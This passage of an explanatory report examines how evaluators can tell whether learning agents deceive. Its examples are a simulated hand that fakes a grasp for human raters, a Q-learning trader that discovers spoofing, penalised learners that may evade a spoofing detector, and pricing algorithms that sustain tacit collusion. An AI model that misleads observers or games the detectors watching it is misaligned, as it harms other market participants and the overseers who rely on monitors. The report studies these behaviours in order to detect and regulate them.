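| Rival has read the job sheet | Feints | Feints | Goes straight |
| Rival has read a blank sheet | Feints | Feints | Feints |
| Rival of a new kind, which can't see the robot's path | Feints | Feints | Goes straight |

Researchers could run a version of this test on DeepNash by setting up the position in which its Scout chased the 8, but with a history in which the opponent had already seen the Scout. Only the opponent's knowledge would differ. I expect the chase would stop, since training included plenty of revealed pieces. Stopping would show that DeepNash's bluffs depend on what the opponent has seen, at least within the rules of Stratego. DeepNash couldn't respond to an opponent who had peeked at its pieces, because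 nothing in its input could represent that.

The closest experiment with a learning agent is *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), which adapts a study of chimpanzees competing for food. A subordinate agent gains 1,000 points for eating food that a dominant agent can't see and loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant can see. The dominant's behavior isn't learned. The dominant and the food appear at random in a 5-by-5 area, so the subordinate has to combine the dominant's position and orientation with the food's position. According to *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018, since revised), the trained agent mostly behaved as if it took account of what the dominant could see, with occasional mistakes.

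This rules out a fixed habit and a simple response to the dominant's presence, but the agent could still have learned a rule about positions and directions. If the dominant can face four ways, there are only 25 × 24 × 4 = 2,400 arrangements of dominant and food, and training rewarded the agent directly for distinguishing them.

Such a rule is much less useful against observers the agent has never met. The evaluator could borrow ToMnet's design and train the feinting robot against rivals with various fields of view, first giving it a few recordings of each rival at work. The test would then use new kinds of rival, such as one that sees only to its left or one whose camera feed is delayed by ten seconds. The robot would have to work out from the recordings what each rival could know, and feint only when a feint could succeed. With 20 new rivals, half of them impossible to fool, a robot that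 decided whether to feint by coin toss would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

A system that fails this test may still mislead people. The simulated hand would fail because it had no information about what the raters could see, and the foraging robots would fail too. For such systems, the evaluator can instead change the observer's information during training. The evaluator would train one copy of the hand with raters who see through a single camera, and another with raters who can also see the scene from the side. If only the single-camera copy learns to fake the grasp, the raters' blind spot caused the behaviour, even though the hand has no representation of a rater.

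## Trading and pricing algorithms

When someone places large orders to buy a stock, other traders may conclude that demand is high and bid up the price. In *spoofing*, a trader exploits this by placing orders they intend to cancel, which misleads others about demand, and then trading at the resulting price. In *tacit collusion*, competing sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, by responding to what the others charge. This needn't mislead anyone, but an evaluator faces a similar question of whether the high prices come from a strategy that takes account of rivals or from something much simpler.

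### A trader that learned to spoof

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, modelled spoofing with reinforcement learning to study what encourages traders to manipulate prices. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, asked whether a learner rewarded only for profit would start spoofing by itself.

Byrd's simulated market had 1,010 other traders. Five hundred made random bids and offers around a private estimate of the stock's value, and another 500 traded whenever the price differed from their estimate. A spoofer's orders could mislead only the remaining ten, which were high-frequency traders that predicted price movements from the order book, the list of orders waiting to be filled.

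Byrd first wrote a spoofer by hand. It buys shares, places further bids slightly below the best current bid, and waits for others to push up the price. While it waits, it moves these bids to keep them near the top of the list but unfilled. It then sells its shares and cancels the bids. Byrd cut the records of all the traders into 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions, about 3.2% of them from the spoofer, and trained a neural network to recognise the spoofer's sequences. The network needed only two facts about each action: whether it placed or cancelled an order, and whether the order was to buy or sell. On roughly 520,000 sequences kept out of training, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

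Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a trader that used Q-learning. A restricted version could only buy immediately, sell, or do nothing. An unrestricted version could also place bids slightly below the market price, and refresh or cancel them. The table's last column gives the average result for the high-frequency traders, excluding the fastest.

| Trader | Mean detector score | Trader's daily profit | Daily result for each order-book reader |
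|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest policy | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Hand-written spoofing policy | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with penalised rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Learner with penalised actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The unrestricted learner started spoofing and earned about 150 times as much as the restricted one. The table shows its profit with orders of 2,500 shares. With orders of 1,500 shares, its profit averaged $120,997 a day. It also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when other traders filled its spoofing bids before it cancelled them.

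This learner had no representation of anyone's beliefs. It observed seven yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it held stock, whether it had unfilled orders and whether selling now would reach its profit target. None described another trader. The conditions allow at most 128 combinations, so with six actions the whole policy fits in a table of 768 numbers. Its behavior fits one of the four explanations for the warehouse robot's driving, a learned response to a cue. The behavior still counts as deception in the functional sense, because bidding while already holding stock was profitable only if it made the order-book readers act as though demand had risen.

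The actions available to the learner made spoofing easy for it to discover. One action placed bids at a suitable distance from the market price, and another cancelled and replaced them in one step. To spoof, the learner only had to put four or five ready-made actions in the right order, which it learned to do within ten simulated days of training. A trader that had to choose the price, size and timing of every order would have to search for much longer. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) concludes from several such studies that spoofing by learning agents "arises often", but simulations built to study spoofing can't show how often it would arise in ordinary trading systems.

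### Penalising what the detector recognises

Byrd tried two ways of using the detector to discourage spoofing. One reduced the reward for a profitable sale:

adjusted reward = profit × (1 − detector score)

The other made an action less likely if adding it to the recent history would raise the detector's score. Both cut the average score to below a tenth, and Byrd concludes that these learners stayed profitable without spoofing.

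The other traders' losses cast doubt on this. Order-book readers lost about 50 times as much to the penalised learners as to the honest policy. A trader with more ways to place orders might well earn more than $517 honestly, but we would not expect the extra money to come from exactly the traders whom spoofing misleads. The penalised learners may have found a form of spoofing that the detector mostly missed. The reward formula can also still favour spoofing, since a spoofing profit of $60,000 with a detector score of 0.9 counts as $6,000, more than ten times what the honest policy earns in a day. An evaluator could check for spoofing by counting how often these learners placed bids while already holding stock. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises.

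*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing strategy adapted to evade a series of improved detectors but became less effective as it adapted. A firm that trains a trader against one detector should therefore test it with another that wasn't used in training.

### Forcing a price cut

The best-known test for tacit collusion is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two Q-learning algorithms repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each chose among 15 prices based only on the last pair of prices, so its policy was a table with 225 rows and 15 columns. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and each was rewarded only for its own profit, with future profit slightly discounted.

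The researchers measured the outcome by the profit gain

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit, π_N is the profit under ordinary competition and π_M is the profit if the two firms acted as a monopoly. In their main experiment, the average gain was 85%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

High prices alone don't establish collusion, because the algorithms might simply have failed to learn that a lower price would pay. Calvano and colleagues therefore require evidence of a scheme that rewards high prices and punishes cuts. Their test has four steps:

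1. Let both algorithms learn until neither policy has changed for 100,000 periods.
2. Force one of them to undercut the other for a single period, choosing the price that brings the most immediate profit.
3. Let it return to its learned policy, and record both prices.
4. Compare its total profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

If both algorithms had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival responded to the cut by lowering its own price about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. High prices also depended on memory and on the weight placed on future profits, as a punishment scheme would require. Algorithms without memory made only modest extra profits, and when the researchers greatly reduced the weight on future profits, the gain dropped to 16%.

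Calvano and colleagues also considered whether prices were just drifting back to a resting point. They argue against this because, after a *small* forced cut, both algorithms cut their prices further before raising them again. Further cuts make sense as a punishment but would be odd in a system that returned smoothly to rest. However, a lookup table needn't behave smoothly, because neighbouring rows can contain quite different prices.

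### Is it punishment?

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of algorithms and got the same pattern. They then froze the policies and tried several other changes. Their price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Change | Expected if the algorithms had learned to deter price cuts | Result |
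|---|---|---|
| One algorithm cuts its price for one period | Rival cuts its price, then both recover | Rival cut in 1,013 pairs, and both recovered in 1,006 |
| One algorithm raises its price for one period | Probably no punishment | Rival cut its price in 960 pairs |
| Each algorithm gets a partner from another training run | Prices stay fairly high | Price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |
| Opponent starts at a high price but responds to any cut with permanently low prices | Algorithm keeps its price high | 77% of algorithms undercut it within four periods |
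| One algorithm switches to the best possible response to its partner | No gain | Profit rose by 17.5% on average |

The result for price rises is the easiest to interpret. A seller benefits when its rival charges more, so there is no obvious reason for a rule that deters price cuts to respond to a price rise with a price war. But a strict rule could punish every departure from the usual prices, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't treat this result as decisive by itself.

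They found a simpler explanation for the recovery. In 914 pairs, the two tables led back to the same prices, or the same short cycle of prices, from all 225 possible starting points, so prices would recover from any disturbance. Even pairs of random tables returned to their earlier prices 70.4% of the time, though they took about 14 steps instead of five.

The algorithms' responses still made a single forced price cut unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. This matters because late in training, algorithms rarely experiment, and when they do, they mostly make isolated price changes like this one. A longer sequence of cuts could often have been profitable, but the algorithms hadn't discovered this. Most plausibly, then, the high prices rest partly on how rivals respond and partly on incomplete learning. Calvano and colleagues had reported much smaller losses from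 imperfect play, averaging 0.2% for the prices that occurred. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference mainly to the range of alternatives each study considered. When they trained five pairs to the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best response fell to 10.4%.

These results come from small lookup tables, and algorithms based on neural networks might learn differently. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied such algorithms with a continuous range of prices. They could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, far sooner than the tables did. In 36% of simulations, learned punishments made a one-period deviation unprofitable. In most of the rest, deviating raised profits, but only by hundredths of a percent. The tests with price rises and new partners would be worth running on these algorithms too.

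### Collusion by punishment or by mistake

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that trading algorithms can reach collusive profits in two different ways. In their simulations, a few informed traders use Q-learning and observe an asset's value, along with the previous period's price and value. Their large orders move the price towards the asset's current value, which reduces the profit for all of them, so they earn the most as a group if each trades cautiously. Other participants trade at random, and the researchers varied the amount of this random trading.

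When there was little random trading and enough investors ignored news about the asset's value, the algorithms learned a *price-trigger strategy*. They traded cautiously while the last price was close to what cautious trading would produce. If it was far off, they all traded aggressively for a period or two, which reduced everyone's profit. The algorithms had only learned which action was most profitable after each kind of price, and didn't infer that one of them had stopped trading cautiously.

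With a lot of random trading, prices said too little about what the other algorithms had done for this strategy to work. The algorithms still traded cautiously, but because of a bias in learning. Suppose an algorithm values an aggressive trade at 10 and a cautious one at 8, and each new result counts for a tenth of the updated value. Leave aside later rewards. If random trading turns the next aggressive trade into a loss of 50, its value becomes

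0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

The algorithm now rates the cautious trade higher and rarely makes the aggressive one, so the mistake persists. An equally lucky result, a gain of 70, would raise the aggressive trade's value to 16. The algorithm would then keep trading aggressively, and later results would bring the estimate back down. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect, and it affects aggressive trades most because their results vary most. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

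Both routes produce cautious trading and high profits, so an evaluator can't tell them apart by watching the algorithms at work. Dou and colleagues separated them with several changes:

| Change | Price-trigger strategy | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Outside shock moves the price | No response to a small shock, and similar aggressive trading after larger ones | No response |
| One algorithm trades aggressively for one period | Both trade aggressively in the next period | The other algorithm doesn't react |
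| More random trading | Collusive profits fall | Collusive profits rise |
| Algorithms care more about future profit | Collusive profits rise | Little effect |

They also retrained the algorithms without access to the previous price. In the setting that had produced price-trigger strategies, the extra profit disappeared. This is stronger evidence than a price war after a forced deviation, because it shows that the high profits depended on information about past trading. The threshold is also informative, because a system that simply returned to rest from any starting point would be expected to respond to small shocks too. But all the shocks in this test were designed to reduce the algorithms' profits, so it's unclear whether a favourable shock of the same size would have triggered the same response.

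### Can there be collusion without agreement?

Dou and colleagues describe their algorithms as colluding "without agreement, communication, or intent". In the Bloomberg column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that this is a contradiction, because to collude is to have a secret agreement.

Economists use the word "collusion" differently. For Calvano and colleagues, it means high prices supported by rewards and punishments, however the sellers arrived at them. Customers pay as much under such a scheme as under a secret agreement. Dou and colleagues also find that collusive trading makes prices less informative and the market less liquid, whichever mechanism produces it.

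Brown's objection is stronger against learning bias than against price-trigger strategies. An algorithm that trades aggressively after a suspicious price is at least responding to something its rivals may have done, whereas one that has wrongly learned to avoid aggressive trades isn't responding to its rivals at all, so "collusion" is a misleading name for its behavior. The remedies also differ, since hiding past prices from the algorithms would break up a price-trigger scheme but do nothing about learning bias, which better training might fix.

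### Evidence from real markets

In 2024, Assad, Clark and colleagues published the best-known study of real prices, which examined German petrol stations. Stations didn't announce when they started using pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Profit margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone should have raised margins at stations without competitors too. Fisher (2025), writing for the American Antitrust Institute, likewise concludes that pricing algorithms in real markets may lower prices at first but raise them over time.

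None of this shows whether the software had learned anything, or what it had learned. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) uses a Q-learning algorithm that ended up punishing a price cut for one period and then forgiving it. The paper notes that a firm could program the same rule directly, and that Q-learning is too slow to learn in a live market. Price wars and recoveries at petrol stations could therefore come from a learned strategy, a rule an engineer wrote, or a manager who adjusts the settings. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) adds that a regulator may struggle to distinguish sellers who price naively from those manipulating the market.

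Price data can show that prices rose, when they rose and whether they respond to a competitor. They rarely show what the software would do in circumstances that haven't arisen, and the tests by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso and by Dou and colleagues depend on knowing this. Technical faults can sometimes help. If a fault made one station raise its price for an hour and its neighbour responded with a price war, that would be evidence against the neighbour's software having a rule that retaliates only against price cuts. But investigators would need many such faults, and a fault might affect both stations at once.

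Public data are even less useful for detecting spoofing. As Byrd explains, they are anonymous, so nobody can tell which orders came from the same trader, and a single cancelled order looks normal. Investigators need records that identify each trader, such as those held by exchanges and brokers. Even these would show only the sequence of orders. To find out why a policy produced it, an evaluator would need a copy of the policy and a simulator.

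### Intent in market law

US law on spoofing is hard to apply to a system like Byrd's. Byrd points out that under the Commodity Exchange Act, an order counts as spoofing only if the trader intends to cancel it before anyone fills it. Under guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the act, reckless trading doesn't count. Byrd infers that spoofing may not currently be a violation if a learning algorithm discovers it and nobody at the firm wanted it.

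Investigators could look for intent in the people who run the system. For example, an engineer might see that a trading algorithm keeps cancelling large bids just after selling, and leave it running. An engineer who never checked would not know about the pattern, so a law that depends on this knowledge could give firms a reason not to check.

Evaluators could also test whether the policy itself intended anything. In the behavioural test by Ward and colleagues, they would guarantee that the price will rise whether or not the policy places its bids, then check whether it still places them. Byrd's learner has no input that could convey this guarantee, but evaluators could instead retrain it in a market where the high-frequency traders ignore its orders. If it no longer placed the bids, the original policy had learned to place them because of their effect on those traders. That would establish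 deception under a definition useful to this field, but it would be a stretch to say that the policy, which is a table of 768 numbers, intended to cancel an order.

A definition based on effects avoids the difficulty. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, for example, covers orders that give false or misleading signals about supply or demand, regardless of what the trader intended.

US competition law has a similar gap because it mostly targets agreements. Harrington (2018) argues in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* that collusion by programs that set prices without human intervention doesn't violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, and suggests how to make it unlawful. Sethi (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that existing law can already be applied to it, because the assumptions that justify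 tolerating tacit collusion between human managers don't hold for algorithms. Collusion would remain hard to prove either way. According to Leslie (2025), US courts have made it harder to prove collusion from circumstantial evidence in markets with few sellers, where price-fixing is most likely.

### What supervisors ask of firms

Supervisors can avoid some of these problems by holding people responsible for how a system behaves. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that advanced trading models could learn to collude or manipulate markets "without the human manager's intention or awareness". They might also learn that they profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. The Bank points to existing market conduct rules and to a British regime that makes named senior managers accountable for what happens in their area. Firms must also manage the risks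 of their models and data. The Bank doesn't set a test for manipulation that a model has learned by itself.

In a 2024 survey, firms across finance described only 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous. In April 2025, the Bank of England saw little sign that firms were widely using autonomous trading models. Trading firms that used neural networks mostly kept a person involved in decisions, partly because the models could behave unpredictably in unfamiliar markets. A year later, the Bank and its regulatory arm warned that firms were extending AI into trading and credit decisions (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates*).

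The Bank has since started running its own simulations. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that April, it said it was working with other countries' authorities to study how AI agents might affect trading, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The tests will focus on herding, in which many systems buy or sell at the same time. Herding can arise when similar models react to the same news, even if none responds to the others, so a simulation designed to find it could easily miss spoofing and price-trigger strategies.
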